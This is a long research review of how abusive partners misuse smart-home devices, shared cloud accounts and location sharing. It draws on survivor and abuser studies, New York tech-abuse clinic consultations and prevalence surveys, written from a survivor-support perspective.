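Almost every option is risky for a survivor who lives with the abuser. The abuser may own the cameras, or the couple may have bought them together to watch a child or a pet, so she cannot easily explain why she wants them removed. He can also undo any change she makes the same day. The survivor with the Ring doorbell kept the household's devices for a time because the partner would have replaced them, which would have strained the family's finances further. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that stopping the abuse is nearly impossible for people in this position.

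After a separation, the survivor can handle the devices without the abuser in the room, but he may still have access to them and may have fewer other ways to reach her. Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often begins or gets worse when the abuser loses physical access to the survivor. Shared children can give him a reason to come back into the house, as happened to Maggie. The couple may also dispute who owns the devices, and his app may keep working even if a restraining order keeps him out of the home.

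Removing an abuser's access can still be difficult after separation. One survivor abused through smart lights couldn't simply remove them because she needed some light in the house to feel comfortable and sleep. The Ring owner was fairly comfortable with technology but couldn't find a reset button on the smart bulbs, and the online instructions for the speaker didn't match its current menus. A friend offered to change the Wi-Fi password and reconnect everything, which took him a couple of hours. Another survivor didn't know how to end the abuser's access to her television and had to wait for him to get bored.

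Survivors usually deal with all this during a larger upheaval, such as a divorce, a custody case or a move. An advocate who had worked with the survivor of the smart-light abuse thought the survivor could have dealt with the lights if they had been her only problem. Another advocate described asking clients to learn how to connect a router while they were trying to stay safe, keep a job and leave a relationship.

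### Where survivors turn for help

Advocates often refer clients elsewhere because they don't feel equipped to handle connected devices. Even a specialist in technology abuse, one of the 17, didn't claim to be an expert on them. Outside services may not know any more. When the Ring owner asked a police officer for help, the officer said the owner probably knew more about it than he did. Outside help does sometimes work, though. In one restraining-order hearing, a judge obtained the code that let a client reset a thermostat her abuser had taken over.

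The British workers had similar worries. One said that working out how to use a device safely was much harder than leaving it as it was, and another said that it could be really hard to remove all of an abuser's access. They wanted training, but several didn't want to become technology experts on top of advising people about housing and the law. Many hoped for a specialist organisation they could refer people to.

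Advocates also often don't find out whether their advice worked, because they may speak to a client once and never hear from her again. Their interviews can show that advocates commonly recommend changing passwords, but seldom whether doing so kept the abuser out or what he did next.

Knittel found that many survivors avoid formal services altogether. They turn to people they already trust, including a friend or relative who is good with technology, and work hard to confirm that what happened to them counts as abuse. Some fear being judged, and many don't know enough about what the devices record to say what help they need. Stephenson and colleagues recruited through support organisations, so they would have missed most people like this. Knittel's interviews help fill that gap, although all 22 took place in one state with people who had already recognised the abuse and were willing to talk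 about it.

Finding the device doesn't always end the fear. Maggie and her new boyfriend searched the house, hired an expert to check it, and replaced her phone. She still worried that her former partner had saved recordings and that someone could do the same to her again.

### Cases reported in 2026

In autumn 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on digital abuse in connected homes. Playtech's Romanian summary of that report, *Casa inteligentă poate deveni o armă*, describes former partners who keep access to household devices, and residents who notice devices behaving strangely but can't tell which account is responsible. It also advises people not to reset devices immediately if doing so could put them in danger. The summary closely matches what the interviewees said, but it is weak independent confirmation because it names no individual case.

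*Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a Washington appeals court upheld a five-year protection order against a man accused of monitoring his former wife in person and through Alexa, her email and her finances. As in the interviews, the device was allegedly just one of several ways he watched her.

In January 2026, Emma Pickering, who leads the technology-abuse team at the British domestic-abuse charity Refuge, described recent cases in which abusers used smart locks to trap people inside or outside a property, and controlled heating and lights from as far away as another country. But The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* adds that most of the reports involved wearable health technology rather than household devices. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* concludes that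 support workers can no longer assume that a survivor is safe because she is physically alone.

One woman who worked with Refuge, called Mina in the reports, left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used cloud accounts still linked to the watch to find her emergency accommodation. According to The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns*, police told her no crime had been committed.

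Mondo's *Zlostavljači koriste AI i pametne satove da prate žene* gives more of Mina's statement. The police returned the watch to her, but a private investigator hired by her abuser found her at her next refuge, and she suspected further tracking. Officers said there was no crime because she had come to no harm. She said that people repeatedly told her to move for her safety when she wanted someone to deal with the technology, and that each move left her more unsettled. All three news reports rely on Refuge and on Mina's account, and none establishes how the investigator found her.

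## What web posts and abusive partners' own accounts show

Survivors can describe what a partner did but usually have to infer what he was thinking. Some people who monitor their partners write about it online, and others talk about it in programmes meant to change their behaviour. These accounts are self-serving and mostly impossible to check, but they are the most direct evidence of why people monitor a partner and how they excuse it.

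### Searching the web for cases

No authority keeps a register of smart-home abuse, so the team that collected the 39 instances in interviews also searched the web for cases. For *Abuse Vectors* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues began with 19 trial searches, such as "spy on spouse smart home", which produced 55 useful results. They turned the wording of these results into 50 query templates, filled the templates with 78 devices and eight kinds of people, and added Google's suggestions until they had 25,000 queries. In October 2021 they ran every query and saved the first page of results, which gave them 70,399 web pages after they removed duplicates.

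Most of the pages were irrelevant, so the researchers trained a filter on hand-labelled examples. It cut the collection to 26,286 pages. In tests it kept 93 per cent of the relevant pages. The paper gives the filter's precision, the share of selected pages that were relevant, as 68 per cent in one place and 58 per cent in another. The researchers then read 320 pages and found that 162 mentioned both a smart device and somebody deliberately using technology to abuse another person. They coded these pages for the target, device, method and motive.

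The 162 pages covered 32 types of device. Seven types, such as hidden cameras, were made for spying, and the rest included kettles, mattresses and lights. The researchers did not confirm that these devices had been used for abuse. They assumed that the reported incidents were true, did not test the products, and included methods that seemed plausible even if a page described them only as possible.

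Search ranking also shaped the sample. The researchers first read the most "popular" pages, those returned by the largest number of their own queries. The top page, returned by 923 queries, recommended gadgets for catching a cheating spouse. It may have ranked highly because somebody was selling the gadgets. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, examined five forums and found that two were almost entirely spyware advertising. On one of these, two accounts each took part in 95 per cent of the threads, one posting the advertisement and the other replying, apparently to push the product up the search results.

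Intimate partners were the targets in 118 of the pages that Stephenson and colleagues coded, about three quarters, but queries about spying on spouses would tend to produce that result. The list of methods is more reliable. When the team repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo eight months later, only 12 per cent of the results matched the earlier ones, yet 56 newly coded pages added just one method. The list therefore probably covers most of the methods an English-speaking reader could have found online at the time, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone used them.

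### Four ways of using a device

Stephenson and colleagues sorted the methods by whether the survivor knows that the device is there and where it is, whether the abuser owns it or shares it with others in his home, and whether he is using its main function or a secondary one. They counted a function as the main one if the device would be useless without it. Video is the main function of a security camera, for example, while location tracking is a secondary function of headphones because they still play music without it. They derived four "abuse vectors", or routes for abuse, from these distinctions.

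| Vector | What defines it | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Covert spying | The survivor doesn't know the device is there, or can't locate it | A woman finds a webcam hidden by her boyfriend, who had spent weeks telling her she was paranoid |
| Unauthorised access | She knows about the device, but the abuser doesn't own it and should no longer control it | A former partner who has moved out keeps changing the thermostat |
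| Repurposing | The abuser owns or shares a device she knows about, and uses a secondary function | A husband listens to his wife's conversations through a smart speaker's intercom function |
| Intended use | The abuser owns or shares a device she knows about, and uses its main function | A husband watches his wife through their indoor security camera |

The vector depends on the situation as well as the device. A husband turning down the heating from his office counts as intended use while he lives in the house and as unauthorised access after he moves out. His account still works after the move, so "unauthorised" refers to who ought to have control. The distinction is less clear in practice than in the table, since a partner may move out and back several times or still own half the house.

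Intended use is the hardest to prevent because the product is working as designed for its authorised user. A survivor can try to find a hidden camera or remove a former partner from the thermostat account, but she can't simply remove a man who lives in the house and may own the account. A manufacturer can restrict a speaker's intercom, but a security camera needs video to work. The login and picture that let a man check on his dog also let him monitor his wife. Stephenson and colleagues found many examples of intended use. They thought repurposing was less common because the main functions usually give an abuser what he wants.

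### Reasons people give on infidelity forums

To study motives, Tseng and colleagues sampled 250 threads from each of the three forums that weren't full of spyware advertising. All three were for people dealing with infidelity. In 370 of the 750 threads, somebody discussed using technology to monitor a partner or otherwise invade their privacy.

Most newcomers described an affair, suspected or confirmed, and asked what to do next. Many wanted only to know how to forgive a partner or move on. Those who wanted to monitor their partner hoped to find out what the partner had done, follow what the partner was doing now, or identify the other man or woman.

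In about a third of the 370 threads, other users encouraged the poster to monitor the partner or to do so more invasively. One person asked for emotional support and within about an hour was advised to go into "full snoop mode". Users discouraged monitoring in only a handful of threads. In one, a man who admitted monitoring his partner through a home security system was told by another user that he sounded crazy and that poring over every detail showed his own insecurity. Some users also warned posters that they could get a criminal record or damage their position in a divorce.

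Bellini, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *So-called privacy breeds evil*, analysed 556 stories of monitoring from infidelity forums. Posters boasted, gave advice on avoiding detection, and asked what to try next. The researchers describe four stages, outlined in Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones*. First, a partner departs from behaviour the poster believes the couple had agreed on. The poster then begins to see the partner differently, gathers evidence, and finally reflects on having gathered it.

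The "agreement" may exist only in the poster's mind. A man quoted by Input wanted to get into his wife's phone partly because she had become more sociable with her co-workers and worked with many men. He also accused her of lying about money and about who she went drinking with, but readers had only his account.

Posters can invent or exaggerate, and a forum about infidelity attracts people who give infidelity as their reason. A man who checks the doorbell camera out of habit, or because he thinks he is entitled to, has little reason to post there. Input also cites a survey by Norton, a security-software company with an interest in the subject. Among Americans who admitted monitoring a partner's behaviour, 44 per cent said they didn't trust the partner and 38 per cent said they were just curious. Most of the curious ones probably wouldn't post on an infidelity forum. The advice also appears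 on TikTok, and *Anti-Privacy and Anti-Security Advice on TikTok* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) covers it for both couples and parents.

### What abusive partners say in person

*Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) pooled seven projects from 2018 to 2021 involving 152 abusive partners in intervention programmes. In a typical programme, a group of eight to twelve people meets regularly with trained facilitators, who press them to take responsibility for their abuse and to change. Some attend by court order and others volunteer. The projects mostly studied digital tools for the programmes, so Bellini searched their records for accounts of technology abuse. In one project, 20 facilitators also discussed how they dealt with such abuse.

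Participants most often disclosed sending hurtful or threatening messages (56 disclosures), followed by smashing devices (43) and monitoring (27). Only two disclosures concerned sexual images. Bellini warns that these numbers don't measure how common each kind of abuse is, because participants admitted most readily to what the group would tolerate. The monitoring included home security systems that abusive partners said they had installed to protect the survivor and children. Her examples don't include thermostats or smart locks, so almost all the evidence about those devices comes from survivors and the web.

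Many participants did not recognise technology abuse in their own relationships. Some defined it as identity theft or online hate. When a facilitator asked one participant about his harassing messages to his partner, he said that everyone sends nasty texts. Participants talked more readily about friends who had abused their partners, or about their own partners who had tracked them. One man said his former partner had cloned his phone, but Bellini couldn't verify this.

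Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Some participants who seemed not to know what technology abuse was could explain at length how a partner's surveillance had harmed them. Bellini also noticed that participants tended to express regret when a message or software log could be used as evidence against them. One thought a text was worse than a spoken insult because the recipient could keep it as proof.

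Others admitted their actions but denied blame. One blamed a "red mist", and another said he had installed tracking software out of jealousy, without thinking straight, after his child's mother took the child away. Jealousy may explain why he started, but tracking continues after a moment of anger has passed. A man who continued an argument by phone thought this was at least better than smashing plates again. Some participants described their online self as almost a different person, and one said he was "much braver" over text.

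Their accounts could understate or overstate what they had done. One participant said he had destroyed his former partner's laptop once, then in a later session admitted to destroying several. Another claimed to switch a survivor's devices on and off by controlling the direction of the Wi-Fi waves, which Bellini judged implausible.

Facilitators often heard about the technology abuse only from the abuser, and they were frequently the first professionals to hear of it. Sometimes a worker supporting the survivor told them more, but raising it with the abuser could reveal that the survivor had talked. One facilitator learned that a participant was controlling a device he shared with the survivor, but could not confront him without putting her at risk.

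Facilitators also interrupted participants who began to explain their methods, in case others in the group copied them. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves gaps in the research. Some facilitators avoided discussing technology altogether for the same reason, although others felt that silence made the abuse seem acceptable.

People in these programmes are unlikely to be typical of abusive partners. Someone has usually noticed their behaviour, or they have sought help, and they have reason to sound reformed. Anonymous forum posters are under less pressure to appear sorry, and some boasted about what they had done. Jealousy and suspicion appear in both groups, so the evidence for them is stronger than for a motive found in only one.

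### Safety, children and suspected infidelity

The reasons people give for monitoring may be genuine, since houses get burgled, babies need watching, and partners have affairs. But a listener can still ask whether the monitoring fits the reason.

To protect participants' anonymity, Bellini combined the words of three abusive partners into one account of a man who set up home surveillance to know whenever his partner went out. An intruder alarm may protect her, but an alert when she leaves only lets him know that she isn't home. If the system were for her safety, she would presumably get the alerts too and be able to turn it off. Some participants who said they were protecting their families called partners who objected "ungrateful" or "dismissive".

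Childcare is harder to assess because parents often have good reason to monitor a child. A camera over a cot also records whoever feeds the baby, even unintentionally. One father in Bellini's research kept his children off social media for fear of sexual predators, then applied the rule to his partner because it was "just not safe for her either". A forum user in Tseng and colleagues' study defended GPS trackers by saying that people use them for autistic children and animals. Both treat an adult partner as someone who can't look after herself. One useful check is whether the monitoring stops when the child is elsewhere.

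Suspicions of infidelity are sometimes correct, and acting on one isn't always coercive control. One woman in the web study invaded her partner's privacy by searching her smart speaker's history for signs that he was unfaithful, but a single search isn't a pattern of control. The greater danger is that the checking never ends, because finding nothing doesn't clear the partner. A poster quoted by Input found nothing in her partner's voicemail, noticed gaps in his call log, and decided that he was deleting entries. Another told readers that they would find something if they kept looking.

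Tseng and colleagues also cite earlier research identifying suspected infidelity as a leading trigger for partner violence among heterosexual couples. A support worker who hears suspected infidelity given as the explanation for monitoring therefore has more reason to ask about the survivor's safety.

### When location sharing stops being consensual

The definition of coercive control suggests some conditions for consensual location sharing, though none of these studies set out to determine when sharing is consensual. Each partner should know what the other can see, and both should agree on what the sharing is for. Either should be able to stop it without being punished. Mutual sharing isn't enough, because two people can see each other on a map while only one has to explain a detour. Accepting a gift isn't consent to being tracked through it, either. In one case from the web study, a husband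 bought his wife a Tesla and then used its app to track her.

One of Bellini's participants had been phoning his wife to find out where she was. When she hung up on him, he put the family on a location-sharing app and considered the "problem solved". Similarly, the man in the combined account texted his partner's friends and set up the surveillance system after she stopped answering his calls. Because both men began this monitoring after the women refused to answer, even the wife's later acceptance of the app's invitation would be weak evidence that she agreed freely.

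The man in the combined account said it was normal to tell your partner where you're going. It is, but a person who does so can decide what to say and when. Another participant valued a family app because it left his partner little room to offer an "alternative account of what they were up to".

Location sharing stays on until somebody changes it, so the couple's behavior is better evidence of consent than the setting. She may not be consenting freely if he questions her about ordinary stops or turns up where she is, or if she avoids a friend's street or leaves her phone at home to escape an argument. Asking once why her location has disappeared could be ordinary concern, but if he interrogates her every time, she can no longer turn it off freely. After a separation, he needs her agreement again, because she gave the earlier permission as part of a relationship that has ended.

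The hardest cases may be couples who stay together after an affair. Tseng and colleagues list convincing a partner to give total access under "coercion and subterfuge". That label is right when the partner agrees out of fear, but it seems less apt when the person who had the affair offers to share their location for a few months to rebuild trust. The betrayed partner is entitled to leave if the other refuses, painful as that would be, but not to threaten them with losing the children or the house. Even a freely made agreement can become coercive if the betrayed partner keeps extending it or treats a request to stop as proof of another affair.

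## What technology-abuse clinics find in shared accounts and phones

At a technology-abuse clinic, trained technologists examine a survivor's devices and accounts with her and help her plan safe changes. Because they can inspect the phone directly, they can check some of what survivors in interviews could only suspect. The best-documented example is the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York, which opened in October 2018 in partnership with the mayor's domestic violence office. The researchers who have studied it also ran many of its consultations, so they were partly assessing their own work.

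### A consultation step by step

Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*. They refined it in focus groups with 56 professionals, including social workers, police officers and lawyers. Survivors need a referral from a caseworker or lawyer who knows their history. Consultants then meet them at one of the city's five Family Justice Centers, which also offer legal help and counselling. Meetings last between half an hour and two hours. In the original trial, the consultants gave only their first names in case spyware on a survivor's phone was recording the conversation.

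The consultants begin by asking a client what worries her most, and the answer is often vague. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analysed consultations with 31 clients from the same trial. Fifteen described a device behaving strangely, for instance static or beeps during calls, and seven said the abuser had "hacked" their accounts or devices. Static on a call could have many causes, so the consultants also ask how the client chooses her passwords, who owns her devices, and whether the children take their own devices on visits to the other parent. They let her lead the conversation and use a questionnaire mainly to catch what she hasn't thought of.

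They then draw a "technograph", a map of the people, devices and accounts in her life and the connections between them. Some clients bring as many as seven devices. The abuser's access may be indirect. For example, he may have no connection to her new phone but be able to open a tablet that shares an account with it.

Part of the inspection is manual, and part is done by a program called ISDi, which reads the list of apps on a phone or tablet through a cable without opening messages or photographs. ISDi flags known spyware, which often hides from the phone's own screens, and "dual-use" apps, such as phone finders, which have a legitimate use but can also help someone spy. It also checks whether anyone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, because removing them lets more powerful spyware run. When the researchers tested six spyware apps, five gave an abuser no sign of the scan, and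 the sixth could send him logs showing that someone had connected a cable.

The manual part covers settings that software can't check, because only the client can say whether a laptop in the list of recent sign-ins is hers, her sister's or her partner's. The consultant and client sit together and go through recent sign-ins, location sharing, backups and family groups, using a written guide for each major service.

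The consultants next try to connect what they have found with what she has noticed, though they seldom get proof. For example, if her password is the name of a child she has with the abuser, he could easily have guessed it, but that doesn't show that he did.

Before changing anything, the client is supposed to go through a safety plan with her advocate or another professional. They discuss what the abuser would notice, what information he would lose, and how he might react. A paralegal in the focus groups could think of some cases where it would be better to leave spyware on the phone and others where it should be removed at once. So a client may leave with a clear explanation but no settings changed. The consultants also suggest that she photograph any evidence before removing it, since several clients had court cases under way.

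The client decides what to change. Consultants say "you could change your password" rather than "you should", and she makes the changes herself. One client in the study by Freed and colleagues didn't want to wait for her advocate. She knew her abuser would be angry, said she would call the police if he did anything, and changed everything that day.

### What the consultations found

Havron and colleagues saw 44 clients over six months and found a security risk, or a plausible route for abuse, in 23 of them (52 per cent).

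| Result | Clients |
|---|---|
| Password that the abuser knew or could guess | 14 |
| Unknown device, or one of the abuser's, with access to an account | 12 |
| Phone plan shared with the abuser or paid for by him | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
| Device with its built-in restrictions removed | 1 |
| No problem found | 19 |
| Concern that the consultants could not explain | 2 |

Some clients had more than one problem. Freed and colleagues report a risk in 14 of their 31 clients, but these clients came from the same trial, so the two samples can't be added together.

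Passwords and account access were much more common than spyware. ISDi flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were false alarms and 61 were dual-use apps. Clients recognised all but one of the dual-use apps. The exception could turn a phone into a remote home-surveillance camera. It was bought while the client lived with her abuser, and she couldn't understand why anyone would use a phone that way. The other two cases of possible spyware were browser extensions. One monitored web browsing, which would explain how an abuser knew what his former partner did online.

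Almost all of these clients had left the abuser, and many had since reset or replaced their devices, which usually removes spyware. An abuser who can read a client's email from his own computer also has little need to install anything on her phone. Only one of the 44 clients still lived with her abuser, so spyware may be more common among survivors whose partners can still pick up their phones.

The 52 per cent is not an estimate of how many survivors have compromised accounts, because clients came to the clinic when they or their caseworkers already suspected the technology, and there was no comparison group. A guessable password counts as a risk here, but happily married people probably also have many passwords that a spouse could guess. A risk may also be unrelated to the client's complaint, as it was in at least one case.

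### How sharing exposes a survivor

Most of the arrangements behind these results began as conveniences. A family phone plan can give the account holder details of a survivor's calls and location even after she has moved out. One client had shared a plan for many years with a close relative of the abuser and no longer remembered her login. A survivor may need the account holder's cooperation to leave a plan unless the law lets her separate her line.

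**Cloud backups** copy photographs, notes and files from a phone to an online account, so anyone who can sign in to the account can see them without the phone. One client found an unfamiliar login in her account on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and took a screenshot as evidence. Her phone would have copied the screenshot to the same account, which the abuser was presumably reading. The consultants suggested that she delete the screenshot, both from her photographs and from the folder of recently deleted ones.

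An abuser who gets into one account can use passwords saved there to get into others. Three clients kept lists of all their passwords in files that synced to a compromised iCloud account, and several emailed new passwords to themselves at addresses the abuser might have been able to open. Others used a compromised account as the recovery address for their social media, so whoever controlled it could reset those passwords. Changing passwords often doesn't help in these cases, because the abuser may receive each new password as soon as the client saves it.

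**Family groups** let several people share purchases, storage and sometimes location. They can be awkward to leave because the same group that exposes a person's information also provides services they use. A client whose abuser had full access to her iCloud account through her child's iPad faced a similar problem. The consultants recommended a new account, but she decided against it because she would have lost hundreds of dollars' worth of music.

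Ten of the 44 clients worried about location sharing. According to Freed and colleagues, in 2019 Google sent a monthly email to people whose location someone else could see, while Apple's friend-finding app sent no reminder. A phone finder can also reveal a location that the owner hasn't shared, because it shows the phone's position to anyone who can sign in to the owner's account.

A child's tablet may travel between the client's and the abuser's homes every week, and in several cases it was the likely route to the client's data. The abuser may have bought it and set it up. A child's device can also receive the security codes for a parent's account, which defeats their purpose. One client had tried to get rid of her child's phone, which came from the abuser, but a court ruled that the child was entitled to it. The consultants could do little more than check such a phone for location tracking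 and explain the remaining risk.

### A composite case

Havron and colleagues illustrate these difficulties with Carol, a composite rather than a real client. Her former husband abused her for several years before she moved out, obtained an order of protection and filed for divorce. He had locked her out of her Gmail account by changing its recovery details to his own, and she lost the contacts she needed for her sales job. Their two children, aged four and ten, live with him part of the time. Carol now has a new iPhone and a new Gmail account, and the children have an iPad that he bought.

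The rest of the case is hypothetical, but it uses problems that the clinic found in real clients. Suppose that Carol signed in to her old Apple account on the new iPhone because it held her photographs. The children's iPad, which is at her former husband's house every other weekend, uses the same account. Notes she writes on her phone also appear on the iPad, and the phone finder shows both devices on one map.

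Carol realises he knows about an appointment she hasn't mentioned to anyone. She changes her Gmail password and saves the new one in her notes, where he can read it on the iPad. He mentions something else from her email, so she changes the password again. By now she is sure he has put spyware on the phone.

The consultants scan the phone and correctly find nothing wrong with it. They find the problem when they ask about the children's devices and map the family's devices. Carol's Apple account lists the iPad under her daughter's name, so Carol may well have seen it before and thought nothing of it.

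Carol needs to disconnect the iPad from her account before she changes anything else, because until then it will receive any new password she saves in her notes. But when her notes stop appearing on it, her former husband will probably guess why, and she has to meet him at the next handover of the children. Her advocate might suggest waiting until after the handover to disconnect it, or meeting him somewhere public. In the meantime, Carol can keep private matters out of her notes and photograph the device list with a camera that isn't linked to the account.

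### Can she trust the list of signed-in devices?

Google, Apple, Facebook and some other services show which devices have access to an account. None of the 31 clients in the study by Freed and colleagues knew about these lists, which were among the consultants' most useful tools. In the larger sample, four clients found devices on their iCloud accounts that they didn't recognise or knew to be the abuser's, and another eight found such devices signed in to their email or social media. If a client recognises her former partner's laptop on the list and never gave him access, that is fairly strong evidence that he has been in the account.

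An entry she doesn't recognise is harder to interpret. It could be his phone, her own old one, or a browser listed under a name she has never seen. The location beside an entry is often only a rough estimate from the internet address. Services also identify a device partly from information the device sends about itself, which a technically skilled person can falsify. An abuser who relies on the ordinary user interface probably wouldn't do this, but 11 of the 31 clients said their abuser had some background or interest in technology or could get expert help.

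A list with no strange entries is weak reassurance. It shows devices, not who is holding them, so Carol's would have looked normal. It may not go back far enough to include a sign-in from last year, and someone else with access to the account may be able to see the list and remove entries. Some services had no such list. In 2019 Freed and colleagues named Amazon as one of them, which would have been a serious gap for anyone worried about an Echo speaker.

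The lists can also show that a problem continues without showing why. One client changed her passwords several times after her consultation and still saw suspicious sign-ins. Her advocate wrote to ask how this was possible if there was no spyware. The consultants discussed possible explanations by phone and offered another appointment, but the study doesn't give the cause. Possible causes include saved passwords and sessions that stay open after a password change.

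### Help by telephone

By March 2020 the clinic had seen 144 clients in person. Then the pandemic closed the Family Justice Centers, and about two weeks later the consultants began working by telephone. In *A Digital Safety Dilemma*, Tseng, Freed and colleagues (2021) studied 24 remote consultations with 23 women and held focus groups with seven consultants. A survivor may have to ask for help on the phone she suspects is being monitored, which is the dilemma in the title.

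Before each call, the caseworker reported whether the client had a safe place to talk and a safe device, meaning one the abuser had never handled. Some clients switched to another device, such as a work laptop. Others weren't sure theirs was safe but decided to go ahead. The test is sensible but incomplete, because Carol's new iPhone would have passed it even though everything in her notes also appeared on the iPad.

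The calls were audio-only to protect both sides' identities, so the consultants could not see the client's screen or run ISDi. Clients read out the names of their apps one by one. One consultant who used a Mac had trouble directing a client to the settings menu on her Windows laptop. Another client struggled to type her password because her hands were shaking. Children, friends or other calls interrupted five of the 24 sessions. In person, a team could look at up to seven devices in one visit, but by phone the consultants came to expect to cover no more than one device or account per call.

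Losing the scanner probably mattered less than it first seemed, since it had rarely found spyware. But many clients mainly wanted to know whether their phones had spyware, and the consultants could no longer check properly. Some consultants saw an advantage in the new arrangement, because clients who found each setting themselves were better able to do it again. Consultants also sent more written instructions afterwards, which added an estimated two or three hours of work to each consultation.

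### Longer cases and traumatic stress

Between December 2020 and August 2021, the clinic assigned each client one consultant, whom she could call, text or email over weeks or months. *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence* (Tseng, Sabet and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers referred 107 clients in this period. The consultants reached 72, and 62 of those took part in the research. The third of referred clients who never got a consultation may have included some of those in most danger. Among the 62 participants, 18 said that only their phone or only their email was safe to use, and two said that neither was.

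The longer arrangement suited people whose circumstances kept changing. Several clients stopped replying for weeks, then got back in touch once they had found a secure way to communicate. But the arrangement took a lot of volunteers' time. The clinic's administrator pointed out that a consultant who spends four months with one client is not helping ten others.

The consultations also showed how hard it is to reassure someone whose fear is reasonable. One client suspected that somebody else had written an email from her consultant because it arrived at an odd hour with an unusual greeting, and the consultant had to confirm by phone that it was genuine. Several clients asked for checks of brand-new phones that had dropped some calls, even though, as far as they knew, the abuser had never touched them. The consultants could say that the dropped calls were very unlikely to be a sign of spying,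 but they could not rule it out.

Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues (2024) studied such reactions in *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions*. They interviewed consultants from three clinics, who described four challenges arising from traumatic stress. They then analyzed transcripts from one clinic and found five patterns in how stress affected the sessions. They used the results to design a new protocol. Stress affects the quality of the evidence as well as the client's comfort, because a consultation depends on whether the client can remember passwords, dates and devices, and follow instructions.

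### Why so few home devices appear

Household devices are almost absent from these records. The 31 clients in the study by Freed and colleagues brought 77 devices, including 46 smartphones, 13 tablets, 12 laptops and three Amazon Echo speakers. The consultants had no checklist for the speakers and inspected them as well as they could.

The referral forms in the 2022 study show a similar pattern. The 62 clients most often named iPhones (39) and laptops (35) as devices of concern, and Google (36) and Facebook (26) as accounts of concern. The published table has no row for cameras, locks, thermostats or speakers. These figures cover only clients' concerns at referral, and the consultations often turned to other concerns. A few clients brought up their home networks, and one wanted to be sure everything was secure, down to the cable modem.

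The way the clinic works partly explains why it finds few cases of smart-home abuse, so the small numbers don't show that such abuse is rare. Clients bring their devices to appointments, but they don't bring doorbells or thermostats. Most had also left the home they shared with the abuser and may have left its devices behind. Some clients asked consultants to search their homes for hidden cameras or listening devices, but the clinic refused because such visits would raise serious safety concerns.

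The findings about accounts still matter for smart-home devices, because an abuser who can read a survivor's email may be able to reset the password for her camera or lock. A consultant who checks only the smart speaker in the kitchen may miss the email account the abuser uses to control it.

### Clean results and unknown outcomes

The consultants found no problem for 19 of the 44 clients in the first trial. Many of these clients were visibly relieved, though one told the consultants that finding nothing "doesn't make my experience any less real". The checks can also miss problems. A consultant may forget a question, the scanner may not recognise a new app, and a client who replaced her phone before the appointment may have thrown away the evidence. The abuser may also be following her in person or hearing about her from a friend, which an inspection of her phone would not reveal.

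The consultants also don't usually learn what happened later. They told Tseng and colleagues in the 2022 study that they had no independent way to find out what they had missed, and that they often heard nothing about whether their advice had led to harm. The city's satisfaction survey got few replies. Clients nearly always thanked the consultants, who took this as politeness and paid more attention to whether a client kept asking the same question. Havron and colleagues said the heads of the centres had told them of no retaliation against a client, but this is limited evidence of safety because the service loses touch with so many people.

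The studies provide good evidence that a consultation can uncover a risk the survivor didn't know about, but very little evidence on whether the abuser's access ends or she becomes safer. Havron and colleagues called for research on whether consultations reduce unauthorised access over time. Such research would require clinics to keep better records about survivors and stay in contact with those who change their numbers to avoid being found.

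Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2024), in *Data Stewardship in Clinical Computer Security*, asked how survivors could have more control over such records. They interviewed 28 support workers and then discussed two ideas with seven consultants and seven clients: letting clients see and correct their own files, and letting them choose who else may use the information. Clients and support workers both found the existing consent procedures rigid and perfunctory. Participants liked the idea of more control, but they worried about the work of judging every researcher's request and still wanted somebody they trusted to look after the data. Keeping detailed files is also risky because, as Havron and colleagues warned, an abuser's lawyers in some places might subpoena a clinic's notes.

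## How common it is: surveys and service records

No survey or service record shows how many people have a partner who abuses them through devices in their home. Published figures on technology abuse range from one woman in a hundred to one adult in two. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and which group they used as the denominator.

Very different percentages can all be correct if they describe different groups. In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 600 live with smart devices and 200 have had an abusive partner. Twelve have had a partner use a home device against them, which is 1.2 per cent of adults, 2 per cent of people with smart devices, and 6 per cent of survivors. If 50 survivors have gone to a support service, including six of the twelve, the rate among the service's clients is 12 per cent, ten times the rate in the town.

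### Adults in general

The highest figure comes from Australia, where Anastasia Powell, Asher Flynn and Sophie Hindes surveyed more than 4,500 adults for a national study published in 2022. They found that 51 per cent had experienced technology abuse at some time in their lives. Of those, 37 per cent named a current or former partner as the person responsible, which is about 19 per cent of all adults surveyed. This figure covers every kind of technology and includes people who experienced only one incident, so it doesn't show how many lived under coercive control, or how many were abused through a smart-home device such as a thermostat rather than a phone.

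Germany published a newer national survey, LeSuBiA, in February 2026. The Federal Criminal Police Office commissioned interviews with more than 15,000 people. According to *Deepfakes, Stalking, Drohungen*, an article on the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik, 20 per cent of women and 13.9 per cent of men had experienced digital violence in the previous five years. Interviewers asked directly about acts that happen only online, such as fake dating profiles and AI-generated nude images. For acts that also happen offline, such as stalking and threats, they first asked about the act and then asked whether the perpetrator had also used digital means.

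"Digital violence" in this sense includes insults from strangers, so it covers much more than abuse by a partner. Stalking is only a small part of it. *Stalking mit digitalen Tools*, from the same site, cites a federal police study in which one woman in 100 had experienced stalking with digital tools in the past five years, a figure that isn't limited to stalking by partners.

The Australian survey covered a whole lifetime and the German one five years, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, commissioned telephone interviews with 1,004 people in April 2026, also covering their whole lives. A quarter had experienced digital violence, about half the Australian rate.

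The wording of the questions probably matters too. Bitkom used the term "digital violence", so respondents had to decide whether their experience counted. The Australian researchers asked about particular behaviours. A woman whose husband tracks her location and questions her about every stop might report it in the Australian survey but not in Bitkom's. She might also deny it in any phone survey if he is in the room.

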